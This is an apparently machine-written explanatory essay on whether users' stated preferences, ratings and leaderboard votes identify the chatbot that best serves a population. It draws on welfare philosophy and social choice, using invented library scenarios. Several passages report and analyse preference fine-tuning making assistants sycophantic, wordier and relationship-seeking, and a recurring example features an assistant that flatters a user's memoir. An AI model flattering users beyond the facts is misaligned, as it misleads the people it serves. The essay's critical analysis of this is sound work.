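# Do users' preferences among chatbots identify the assistant that serves a population best, and how can that be measured?

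## What users say, what they choose and how they fare

AI assistants, or chatbots, are programs that answer questions and do written work in conversation. They run on large language models, which companies train on large amounts of text and then, usually, on people's judgments of the models' replies. Many people choose their own assistant, but often somebody else chooses for them. A public library service, for example, might put one assistant on the computers in all its branches. Its visitors include students, people filling in benefit claims, pensioners who have never used such a program and people who read English with difficulty. The library has many models to choose from; Arena (2026), which runs a widely cited public ranking, listed 427 on 22 November. The librarians can ask visitors which assistant they like, watch which one they use, or find out how well they do with it.

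A *stated preference* is what a person says they want or like. A *revealed choice* is the assistant they pick, keep using, spend time on or pay for. *Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for them, and here it means the part that depends on which assistant they use. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and welfare can't be measured directly, so evaluators measure *outcomes*, which are signs of welfare such as an exam mark, a correctly completed claim or a score on a loneliness questionnaire.

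What a user says she wants, what she chooses and what helps her most can all differ. Suppose a library is trying out three assistants, and a visitor is studying for a bookkeeping certificate. In a survey beforehand, she says she wants the one that makes her attempt each problem before it helps. But every week, with forty minutes until closing, she opens the one that gives full worked answers. She would learn most from the third, which checks her own attempts and points to the line where she went wrong. She found it curt and dropped it after one try. She has neither lied nor acted foolishly, and her choice shows that she is short of time, which her survey answer did not. The library would pick a different assistant depending on whether it relied on her survey answer, her usage or her exam result.

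Revealed choice is also limited once the service has installed a single assistant. Visitors can then only use it or not, so the usage log no longer shows which of several assistants they would have picked.

### Survey answers, ratings and votes

Stated preferences can be recorded in several ways, which provide different information. The most general record is a survey answer about what assistants should be like. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected such answers in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, along with the same people's ratings of replies from 21 models. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the data for 1,396 of the participants. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the importance of helpfulness at about 90 on average, factuality at 89 and fluency at 87. A library that ran this survey would learn that its visitors want correct,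 helpful, readable answers, but it could rule out almost no assistant on the market on that basis.

Survey answers are also a shaky basis for choosing between assistants, because the qualities users say they value poorly predict which replies they will like. Chen and colleagues compared people's stated priorities with the ratings they gave to 29,347 replies. Participants who ranked a quality highly tended to favour replies from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not replies that scored higher on a text measure designed to capture it. Features the survey had never mentioned, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, were associated with ratings at least as strongly as those text measures were. Part of the gap between priorities and ratings may come from the text measures, since counting words and phrases is a crude way to detect factuality.

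An *in-conversation rating* is closer to the product, because a person reads a particular assistant's reply, or finishes a conversation with it, and marks it on a scale. The literature has no settled name for these ratings. Kirk and colleagues call such a rating a "contextual preference" to distinguish it from the economists' term "revealed preference", which carries assumptions about how to infer what people want from what they choose. Chen and colleagues call the same ratings "revealed preferences". Here they count as stated preferences, because participants report how much they like something by moving a slider. Hypothetical prices are also stated preferences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people for the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants. Participants in the same experiment could also make small revealed choices,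 namely which assistant to write to first and how many turns to give it.

The *pairwise vote*, a judgment of which of two assistants' replies or conversations is better, contains the least information of the three records. Someone who would rate two replies 85 and 80 casts the same vote as someone who would rate them 85 and 10, so an analyst can turn ratings into an order but not the reverse. Votes do avoid the problem that one person's 70 may be another's 50. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose votes for their ranking site because they saw little hope of getting a large crowd to share one grading standard.

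### How a leaderboard turns votes into scores

The site Arena, formerly LMArena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any request, and two models answer side by side with their names hidden. The visitor can keep chatting before voting for one of the models or choosing "tie" or "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are known do not count towards the ranking, which keeps a company's reputation from influencing it. Anyone can vote, as often as they like. LMArena required at least 1,000 votes before listing a model.

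A simple percentage of wins would mislead, since an assistant that met weak opponents would look strong. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each assistant one score and ties the scores to the chance of winning:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score a − score b)))

If two assistants have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning the vote. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring assistant a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only gaps matter, so adding ten to every score would change no prediction. A computer finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable, so a win over a strong opponent raises a score more than a win over a weak one. The method assumes that one score per assistant is adequate for all voters and, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out, that the comparisons are an unbiased sample.

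Arena's public page uses a different scale, which stretches the scores and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026), a lead of 400 points on that scale means odds of about ten to one, so a gap of 1 in the formula equals roughly 174 displayed points. Converting points to odds helps show what a difference in rank means. On 22 November 2026, after 9.2 million votes, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's list for everyday chat with 1,527 points. Its 7-point lead over second place gives it about a 51% chance of winning a vote between the two, and its 34-point lead over fifteenth place gives it about a 55% chance against that assistant.

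The timing of the vote also matters, because the bookkeeping student would have voted months before her exam. In the data that Chiang and colleagues had gathered by January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so the typical voter compared only one pair of replies before voting.

### From one person's preference to a whole population's good

To get from votes to the library's decision, the librarians must make two inferences. The *personal link* runs from a person's preference to that same person's welfare: do people like the assistant that serves them best? The *population link* runs from the combined preferences to the welfare of everybody the decision affects: does adding them up pick the assistant that is best for the population? Kirk and colleagues raise a doubt about each. People may prefer something at odds with their own interest, out of short-sightedness or for want of information,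 and they may prefer something incompatible with the interests of others. (The same paper uses the word "welfare" for average ratings and for how often people would choose a model. Both are measures of preference in the sense used here, so its welfare results do not test the personal link.)

There is some reason to doubt that people fare best with the chatbot they prefer. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues gave an ordinary model *preference fine-tuning*, which is further training on people's ratings or votes so that it produces replies they favour. Participants liked the fine-tuned versions better than the original. The training also made the model wordier, more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and more prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user beyond what the facts warrant. The researchers fear that these traits cause long-term harm, but participants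 gave their judgments in a single session averaging 52 minutes, so that remains a hypothesis.

Users may also be unable to see the qualities that matter. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talked with pairs of assistants for at least three turns and compared them. They declared a tie about 10% of the time when asked for an overall winner, but 65% of the time when asked which was better on trust, ethics and safety. The assistants may not have differed on trust, ethics and safety, or the conversations may not have tested them. Either way, participants usually named a favourite without having seen a difference on the quality that a library might care about most.

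Which assistant users prefer also depends on who belongs to the population. In the same study, a French model, Magistral Medium, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Employees of Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, wrote the study. Language can matter even more than age. Moondra and colleagues analysed some 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models and found that Grok 4, among the top five overall, came last when they counted only votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Rankings based on small groups of votes are unstable, so the exact place is unreliable, but a branch library with many Arabic-speaking visitors could not safely rely on the overall ranking.

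Young and old may each be right about what suits them, so this kind of disagreement does not show that the personal link fails. Two invented cases with ten visitors and two assistants show that either link can hold while the other fails. Welfare is scored from 0 to 10, and both cases assume that a point means the same for everyone and that the library counts every visitor equally.

| | Visitors | Welfare with A | Welfare with B | Votes for A | Votes for B |
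|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North branch | 6 confident readers | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| | 4 struggling readers | 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| | Average or total | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6 | 4 |
| South branch | 5 students | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| | 5 form-fillers | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| | Average or total | 6.5 | 5.0 | 6 | 4 |

At the north branch the personal link is perfect, since every visitor votes for the assistant that serves them better. Assistant A wins by six votes to four, but it is the wrong choice because the six gain a little from it and the four lose a great deal. Votes don't measure the size of those gains and losses. At the south branch A also wins by six to four, and it is the right choice even though the personal link is absent. Three in five students and three in five form-fillers vote for A, perhaps because they enjoy its manner, so the librarians can't use a visitor's vote to tell which assistant suits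 that visitor.

The Bradley–Terry model would treat the two branches alike. A vote of six to four puts A ahead by 0.41, or about 70 points on Arena's displayed scale. That is twice the gap between first and fifteenth place on the November list. More votes in the same proportions would make the lead more certain, but they would not bring the north branch closer to the right answer.

The south branch got the right result by luck, but a group's preferences can reliably identify the best assistant even when each person's preference is a weak guide to what serves that person best. Suppose one assistant is best for everybody and each of 1,000 voters, judging independently, has a 55% chance of spotting it. Any single vote is weak evidence, yet the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time because the individual mistakes largely cancel out. They don't cancel out when they share a cause.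 If a flattering manner sways every voter the same way, so that each has only a 45% chance of spotting the better assistant, the majority will almost always be wrong, and adding voters will make a wrong result more likely. So for a library choosing one assistant, shared errors in visitors' judgments are a bigger problem than independent ones.

### Regret

*Regret* is the welfare lost by choosing the assistant that a measure ranks first instead of the best one. At the north branch, the vote picks A, which gives an average of 4.0, when B would have given 6.2, so the regret is 2.2 points per visitor. Choosing by coin toss there would have given an average regret of 1.1 points, half as much. At the south branch, the vote's regret is zero.

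This is a different test from asking whether a measure ranks the whole field correctly. A leaderboard can misplace every assistant below the first without harming the library, provided the one at the top is the best. It may do great harm if it puts a harmful assistant first, even if the rest of the ranking is nearly all correct. Confusing the two best candidates hardly matters when they serve people almost equally well. Regret also depends on whose welfare goes into the average. It is 7 points among the north branch's four struggling readers and zero among the six confident readers. Regret can't be measured from votes, however many there are. The librarians would have to find out how people fare with each candidate, including the ones that visitors voted down.

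## Deciding what it means to serve someone well

The welfare points at the two branches were invented. To assign real ones, a library would first have to decide what the points measure. Philosophers, who often call welfare "well-being", distinguish it from moral goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants, but disagree over whether to count people's actual wants or the wants they would have if they knew more. Objective list theorists name several goods, such as knowledge, health and friendship, and deny that their value comes down to pleasure or to getting what one wants.

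### One user and four standards

Suppose Desmond, a retired bus driver, is writing a memoir for his grandchildren and has tried two assistants. The flattering one corrects his spelling and calls every chapter vivid and moving. The blunt one tells him that the chapters drag and that he has told the strike story twice, and it shows him where to cut. He prefers the flattering one and uses it every morning. Suppose also that his grandchildren will thank him for the book but stop reading at page ten, and that they will never let him find out.

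Even if welfare means satisfying the preferences people actually have, the assistant they prefer may not serve them best. Counting only present desires gives absurd results, as in the encyclopedia's example of a boy who, furious that his mother has forbidden a nightclub, holds a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger. A more careful desire theory looks at a whole life and gives priority to desires about its overall shape. Desmond wants pleasant mornings, but he wants much more to write a book that his grandchildren will read, and he prefers the flattering assistant partly because he believes it is helping him do that. The blunt assistant serves him better, judged by his own strongest desire. Most preferences among assistants resemble his, because people want an assistant as a means to something else. Even a desire theorist must therefore check whether the assistant helps people get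 what they want it for.

Informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more, correct for ignorance. A young monk who grew up in a monastery may choose to stay only because he has no idea what life as a cook or a gardener would be like. Desmond might switch assistants if he learned that the flattering one praises nearly everything and if he saw a stranger's honest reaction to his pages. He might also reply that at his age he would rather enjoy his mornings, in which case this standard favours flattery. Critics think the standard is too permissive. John Rawls imagined a brilliant, fully informed mathematician whose overriding desire is to count blades of grass, and philosophers still disagree about whether that would be the best life for her. The encyclopedia adds that a person must actually have a desire for its satisfaction to benefit her, so giving Desmond what he *would*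 want if he knew more, while leaving him ignorant, satisfies no desire of his. An evaluator who uses this standard should therefore inform people and then ask them what they want, rather than guess their answers.

Hedonists would favour the flattering assistant, because Desmond enjoys his mornings and never learns the truth. Their opponents would compare him to someone in Robert Nozick's experience machine, which can make its user feel he is writing a great novel when no novel exists. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure from life when they value achievement for its own sake, so our reluctance to plug in may be a habit that increases our pleasure. Their verdict on Desmond depends on his never finding out. If a granddaughter let the truth slip, one bad month might outweigh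 the pleasant mornings.

A list of goods that includes knowledge and achievement favours the blunt assistant, which gives Desmond a true picture of his work and helps him improve it. Friendship might count against it, because if the criticism disheartened him so much that he stopped coming to the library, he would lose the company as well as the book. The list alone does not determine how much weight each good should get. Critics also call such lists élitist, since knowledge would count as good for Desmond even if he neither wanted nor enjoyed it. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, in which such goods benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. Under that theory, the blunt assistant's candour benefits Desmond only if he comes to welcome it.

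### Preferences as evidence

Some philosophers think that welfare consists in having one's preferences satisfied, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* maintains this for informed preferences. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject that view because people care about things other than their own good, and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. They still think economists may treat preferences as *evidence* of welfare.

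What an evaluator has to check depends on which view is right. If satisfying Desmond's informed preferences is what makes his life go better, the evaluator only needs to establish what those preferences are and whether they were satisfied. If his preferences are only evidence of what makes his life go better, other evidence can outweigh them, and whether he fares better with an assistant he likes is an empirical question.

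Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists the conditions under which Hausman regards a choice as good evidence. The person has true beliefs about the options, judges competently what is good for her and is choosing with her own good in view. Desmond does not fully meet any of these conditions. He thinks the praise reflects the quality of his chapters, he can tell whether he enjoyed the morning but not whether a chapter drags, and he is writing partly for other people's benefit. By contrast, a visitor who asks two assistants how to get to the hospital by bus knows what she needs, is asking for herself and will find out that afternoon whether the answer was right. Her preference, at least if she gives it after the journey, is much better evidence than his, so a library might reasonably rely on preferences for some tasks and not for others.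 Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, concludes that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when the conditions fail.

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that defenders of the evidential view have yet to show that even self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are the best evidence of welfare we have. Hersch objects to how Hausman tells when people judge their own good competently. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment is good for people and illness is bad. Hersch points out that platitudes also support satisfaction surveys and other measures, so they give no reason to favor preferences when these conflict.

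Hersch's clearest example is a study of colonoscopy patients. Their preferences had almost no correlation with how long the procedure lasted (0.03), but a fairly strong one (0.67) with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. By that average, a procedure that ends after several minutes at a pain level of 8, its worst, scores 8. Adding five more minutes at level 2 lowers the score to 5, although the patient has suffered everything in the shorter procedure and more. A patient guided by memory would therefore choose the longer procedure, even though a hedonist who adds up the pain of each moment would choose the shorter one. If people remember conversations in a similar way, an assistant that ends each session warmly could earn better ratings than the session as a whole deserves.

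Hersch leaves policymakers with three options, none of which he likes: adopt a theory of well-being, choose a measure on practical grounds, or give up promoting well-being through policy. A library could begin by measuring enjoyment, informed preference and the quality of people's finished work. If the same assistant came first on all three, the librarians could choose it without deciding what well-being is. They would need to choose between accounts of well-being only if the results conflicted.

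### What an assistant should follow

AI researchers face a similar question in *alignment*, the task of making AI systems act according to human purposes or values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a system might follow. In Desmond's case, they lead to quite different replies.

| What the assistant follows | Gabriel's meaning | What Desmond might get |
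|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | He types "check chapter three", and it corrects the spelling |
| Expressed intentions | What he means by that | It also flags the repeated strike story |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | He keeps returning to praise, so it praises him |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if rational and informed | It suggests cuts, if he would want them once he knew how readers react |
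| Interests | What is best for him, objectively speaking | It criticises him, but not so harshly that he gives up |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or society defines it | It refuses to embellish a false story about a former workmate |

An assistant can therefore do well on a test of following instructions and still serve its user badly. Of the six, revealed preferences are the closest to what a usage log records. Gabriel doubts that we can infer them reliably and that they deserve authority. Many goals fit the same behaviour. Desmond may open the flattering assistant for the praise, or because its icon comes first on the screen. Behaviour also reveals little about rare situations such as emergencies, where a good reply may matter most. People also want things that harm them, want to restrict or hurt others, or want too little because they are used to having little. *The Ethics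 of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since a person can click on something without benefiting from it.

Better information and reasoning remove only some of these problems. As Gabriel notes, following David Hume, a perfectly informed and rational person may still aim to hurt himself or somebody else. An assistant that serves its user's interests deals better with self-harm, but stealing might be in Desmond's interest even though he has no right to do it. Gabriel therefore favours moral principles that let users direct the assistant within limits. Those principles concern how an assistant ought to behave, which covers more than how well its user fares.

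Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so those preferences often depend on the situation. Preferences can also be incomplete. Desmond may find neither a funny chapter nor a truthful one better, yet not regard them as equal. If he did, a small improvement to the funny one would make him prefer it, but he may remain just as torn. A score that puts every option on a single scale can't represent this.

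Their argument also applies to the ratings that companies use in training. Someone who compares two replies usually judges how good each is *as a reply*, for instance how closely it follows the request. That is a much narrower judgment than whether the assistant is good for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such judgments for bounded jobs like planning a trip or doing mathematics homework, where people are generally willing to trade one consideration against another, but object to extending them to an assistant that helps someone in many parts of life.

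Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not presume to know what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending that one is best. It respects the values behind a request, lets them develop without manipulating them, and takes other people into account. An evaluator could test whether an assistant behaves this way, but good conduct does not guarantee a good outcome. An assistant could fully respect Desmond's autonomy and still leave him with an unreadable book. The paper also leaves the ideal to be defined through negotiation among everyone with a stake in it. Preferences still serve as information about what people care about, which brings the proposal close to Hausman and McPherson's view.

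### When people have learned to want less

In the fable, a starving fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fable to argue against making the satisfaction of people's wants the criterion of justice. Under that criterion, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't harm him, since he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he would never get them. Elster calls preferences formed this way *adaptive*.

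The economist Amartya Sen, whom Gabriel quotes, worried about people who accept having little because they have long suffered misfortune. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which discusses young people who had rejected higher education, distinguishes this concern from Elster's. Elster's fox makes up a reason afterwards, while Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are more concerned with self-abnegation, in which people come to expect little for themselves.

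Both could distort a library's results. A blind visitor whose screen reader never worked with an assistant's voice feature may say she doesn't like talking to computers, and so never join a trial of a voice feature that works. A Somali speaker who has only received clumsy answers in his language may rate a reply 80 out of 100 when someone used to better service would rate it 40. Average ratings would then hide that he gets worse service. Pairwise votes offer some protection, but only if at least one candidate's answer is fluent, because he can recognise it as better when he sees it beside a clumsy one.

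Asking how people feel has the same problem, since those who have adapted may be content. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that writers often cite adaptation as a reason to reject the view that well-being is happiness. A list of goods is less vulnerable to this problem. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, defends a list of central human capabilities while acknowledging that it includes things many women have not wanted for themselves. Her goal is *capability*, a real opportunity to do something, and she leaves people free not to take it up. On this approach, the library should find out whether the blind visitor *could* use the voice feature, and it would not count against the service if she could but chose to type.

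Adaptation is not always a defect, however, and few writers would dismiss adaptive preferences altogether, as Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal of them separates the worthy ones from the rest. Desmond once hoped to find a publisher, but he gave that up and now wants to write for his family. If he looks back and is glad of the change, an evaluator should not treat his present aim as damaged. But Bruckner's test has a weakness, because someone who expects little may also approve of expecting little. The test is harder to pass by resignation alone if people try the option they had ruled out before they are asked for their appraisal.

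### When the assistant changes the user

An assistant may also change a person's preferences. Suppose Desmond could spend six months with either assistant, and would rate them out of 10 as follows.

| Who is judging | Flattering assistant | Blunt assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Desmond before he starts | 7 | 5 |
| Desmond after six months of flattery | 9 | 2 |
| Desmond after six months of criticism | 4 | 8 |

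Whichever assistant Desmond used, he would end up satisfied with it and think the other one worse. The figures are invented, and only experiments can show how much using an assistant changes what people want. But if it does so even moderately, the librarians must decide which of Desmond's possible preferences to judge the assistants by.

Asking him before he starts prevents an assistant from getting a better rating by changing his tastes, but it also leaves out benefits he can't yet appreciate, such as learning to find criticism interesting. If they ask him afterwards, an assistant can score well by making its users easy to please. Derek Parfit describes an extreme case, recounted in the encyclopedia, of a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, and going without it causes severe suffering. If every satisfied desire counted as a benefit, addiction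 would make people better off. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole avoids that conclusion, since most people would rather not become addicts.

Adding up the judgments of earlier and later selves doesn't settle the matter either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that someone has to decide how much weight each period gets, and that the method treats a person as a series of moments instead of one life. Desmond's later self also depends on which assistant he uses, so the sum would partly reflect a taste that the assistant had produced.

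It may help more to look at how the preference changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast learning and reflection, which can leave someone better informed, with adaptation to an addictive or oppressive setting, which doesn't. Relying on informed preferences can accommodate a change that comes from learning, but it doesn't settle what to do when a person's values have simply shifted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that nobody has an obvious way to separate legitimate shifts from illegitimate ones. An evaluator can still ask Desmond at the outset whether he would mind coming to depend on praise, then explain six months later how his taste has changed and ask whether he is glad of it. If he objects both times, that is strong evidence against the assistant. If his answers conflict, the evaluator should report the conflict, because averaging them would conceal it.

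### The objection from paternalism

All of these alternatives to actual preference allow somebody else to conclude that Desmond is wrong about what is good for him. He is a competent adult writing about his own life, and he knows things that no evaluator does, including how much a cheerful morning means to him since his wife died. The evaluator is judging from a questionnaire and personal opinions about prose. Officials have often been confident but mistaken about what was good for other people, and when an official chooses for a whole city, a mistake affects everyone. Even if the evaluator were right about the memoir, Desmond is entitled to write it badly.

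Appealing to informed preference can disguise an evaluator's own preferences, even though it may seem more respectful. If she may set aside any choice she considers uninformed, she can set aside every choice she dislikes and still claim to be giving people what they "really" want. Dismissing preferences as adaptations to hardship is worse in one respect, since it discounts what poor and disadvantaged people say precisely because they are disadvantaged. Nussbaum doesn't claim to escape the problem completely. She admits that the idea of choice in her list emphasises a kind of critical reasoning that many people's lives do not reflect.

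Part of the answer is that judging what is good for someone differs from making him do it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person could hold a highly elitist theory of well-being and still oppose all paternalistic interference. The list of goods can also include autonomy. The librarians could measure how people fare with each assistant, publish the results and let Desmond keep using the one he likes. This answer is weaker when the library installs a single assistant for everyone. But a popular vote would also override some visitors' preferences, so the library would still have to justify its choice.

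More importantly, the standard can be Desmond's own considered judgment. The evaluator lets him use both assistants long enough to know them, shows him what readers thought of the pages he wrote with each, and asks him again when he isn't rushed. She decides in advance what facts everyone will receive, so she can't keep adding more until people agree with her. If Desmond still chooses flattery, she records that as his answer. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) suggests another way to let users supply the standard. It defines values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are only means to something else, and proposes asking people about choices they made using those criteria. Desmond might describe a time when he told a friend an unwelcome truth, and say whether he would want the same from an assistant.

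This reply convinces me that evaluators don't have to impose their own values, but they still have some influence because someone must select the facts and decide how long a trial should last. A user's considered judgment also can't justify harm to third parties.

### What each standard requires an evaluator to measure

| Standard | What the evaluator must find out |
|---|---|
| Actual preferences | What people want from the assistant and from the task it helps with, and whether they get it |
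| Informed preferences | Which assistant they choose after using each one and learning the relevant results |
| Good experience | How they feel during use and afterwards, for long enough to catch delayed effects |
| A list of goods | What they know, how healthy they are, what company they keep and what they could do if they chose, with the weights stated in advance |

A pairwise vote after one reply meets none of these requirements in full. It comes closest to recording an actual preference, but it doesn't show whether the person achieved what she wanted the reply for. Questions about satisfaction with life as a whole, common in social surveys, also need care because they may not measure good experience. Someone who has had a miserable year finishing a book may truthfully report that she is satisfied. *Life satisfaction theories* argues that the theory behind these questions amounts to a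 desire theory about one's life overall.

If assistants change their users, the timing of an evaluation matters under every standard. To compare Desmond's later wishes with his earlier ones, an evaluator must record the earlier ones before Desmond starts using the assistant, because his memory of them may change along with his taste.

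## Deciding whose interests count

Desmond's memoir matters mostly to Desmond and his family. But other people ask an assistant to write a complaint about a neighbor, or to say who was right in a quarrel with a husband, and the answer may help or harm someone who has never used the assistant. So the librarians have to decide who belongs to the population before they can say which assistant serves it best.

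Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that a society has no single combined ethical view for an AI system to follow, because the result depends on three decisions the designer must make: whose views to include (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*). An evaluator who adds up welfare faces the same three decisions. A vote can't settle standing, because someone must first decide who may vote on it. Baum notes that women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

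### How the boundary changes the answer

Suppose people at one branch mostly want help with complaints to neighbours about noise, parking and fences. The library is considering three assistants. The "advocate" takes its user's side and writes the most forceful letter it can. The "mediator" asks what the neighbour might say and drafts a milder letter that suggests talking. The "interpreter" writes plain letters and is the only one that works by voice and in languages other than English. The paying users are mostly landlords who live elsewhere, while the free users live beside the people they write to. The invented figures below are points of welfare gained or lost per person, compared with having no assistant.

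| Whose welfare | People | Advocate | Mediator | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users | 10 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Free users | 30 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| People kept out by language or access | 20 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Neighbours who only receive letters | 40 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| *Average, paying users* | 10 | **8.0** | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| *Average, all current users* | 40 | 4.3 | **4.5** | 3.3 |
| *Average, everyone who could use it* | 60 | 2.8 | 3.0 | **4.2** |
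| *Average, everyone affected* | 100 | 0.1 | **2.6** | 2.1 |

The advocate is best for the paying users, the mediator for current users as a whole, and the interpreter for everyone who could use the service. If the neighbours count too, the mediator is best again, and the harm the advocate does to the people its users write to cancels nearly all the good it does its users. Choosing the advocate would then mean a regret of 2.5 points per person. The library should decide whose interests count before the trial, because anyone who could decide after seeing this table could pick the winner.

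The sizes of the groups matter too. If language or access kept out 29 people instead of 20, the interpreter would come first even among everyone affected. The librarians can't learn the right number from the usage log, because none of those people appear in it.

Baum gives the example of a driverless car, where driving fast suits the occupants but driving slowly saves energy and suits almost everyone else. He cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives them standing but denies it to everyone else. An assistant that learns from its users' ratings does much the same to the neighbours, because the person who receives the letter never rates it.

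### Payers, current users and people who could use it

A company can argue that it should judge its assistant by how well it serves paying customers, because they fund it. If it disappoints them, they will leave, and the assistant may then shut down for everyone. What people pay also gives some indication of how much they care, which a vote does not, although it depends on what they can afford too. If a public library provides the assistant, the same argument would also count the interests of many people who never visit, because their taxes help fund the service.

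The argument for counting all current users rests on consent. They chose the assistant, they know what it is like, and they live with the results. This argument is good in Desmond's case, where a bad choice mainly harms him, but much weaker for letters of complaint, because the neighbour has agreed to nothing. Counting only current users also leaves out many of the people whom the assistant served badly, because they will have stopped using it. A library that asks only those who remain will tend to choose a replacement like the assistant it already has. Counting all users went badly wrong for Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from whichever Twitter users wrote to it. In Baum's terms, this gave those users standing, and they soon taught it obscenities.

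A public service has reason to consider everyone it is supposed to serve, not only its users. The blind visitor whose screen reader never worked with the voice feature, and the Somali speaker who has seen only clumsy answers, may have given up on assistants altogether. An evaluation that covers only users would not record that the service failed them. But defining the population as "everyone who could use it" would make the population change with the candidate, since the 20 people in the table can use the interpreter and neither of the others. The library can avoid this by starting from the residents it has a duty to serve, whether or not they can use a particular program.

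Children belong to that population, and evaluations easily miss them. Baum observes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15 and that excluding so many people is arguably unfair in itself. He thinks the damage may be small as long as parents have standing, because parents invest so heavily in their children. That seems reasonable for homework help, but less so when a mother asks an assistant to judge her quarrel with the children's father. An assistant that always tells her she is right may please her while making the household worse to grow up in. Only studies of relationships can show how often that happens.

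### Everyone affected

The widest boundary draws on an idea from democratic theory, that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, argues that people who have a say in the decisions that significantly affect their lives can limit the risks they face, while people without a say are likely to be at the mercy of forces they barely control. A tenant who receives a threatening letter every week, written in two minutes by a program she has never seen, is one of the people without a say.

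Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw a similar boundary in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. For preference fine-tuning, they take the relevant population to be the people an AI system will affect, whose preferences developers would ideally consider. They note that in practice developers have recruited raters through online marketplaces for paid tasks, such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. These raters therefore have an influence over the assistant that people who receive letters it writes don't have.

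Critics object that the principle sets no natural limit on who counts as affected. A harsh letter affects the neighbour, but also her children, the colleague who covers her shift after a bad night and the official who handles her reply. Who is affected also depends on which assistant the library chooses, so the librarians would have to choose one before they knew whom to ask. One solution, associated with the political philosopher Robert Goodin, is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading of the principle, but that it leaves the principle unable to draw boundaries, which was its original purpose.

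This objection damages a scheme for handing out votes more than it damages an evaluation of welfare. If everyone who is even slightly affected gets a full vote, the colleague has as much power as the neighbour. In a sum of welfare, a slight effect adds only a little, so the librarians can usually stop at the people whom the letters affect substantially. They should still check for small effects on very many people. If 2,000 residents each lost 0.1 points because they came to trust their neighbours less, the total loss would be 200 points, more than the 160 that the 40 recipients lose because of the advocate.

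Conitzer and colleagues also consider avoiding the conflict by building separate systems for different groups. The library could install the interpreter alongside the mediator, which would help people excluded by their limited English. Splitting works less well when one group's choice affects another. Being free to use the mediator doesn't help someone whose neighbour uses the advocate. Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate systems may conflict, and two neighbours who each use an advocate could keep up a feud for years.

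### Wishes to harm and wishes to impose

An evaluator can give everyone standing without counting everything they want. Suppose sixty people on a street dislike a family of four and would enjoy seeing a petition drive them out. If each of the sixty gains half a point of pleasure and each member of the family loses seven points, the gains come to 30 and the losses to 28. An evaluator who simply added these up would favor the assistant that wrote the most hostile petition.

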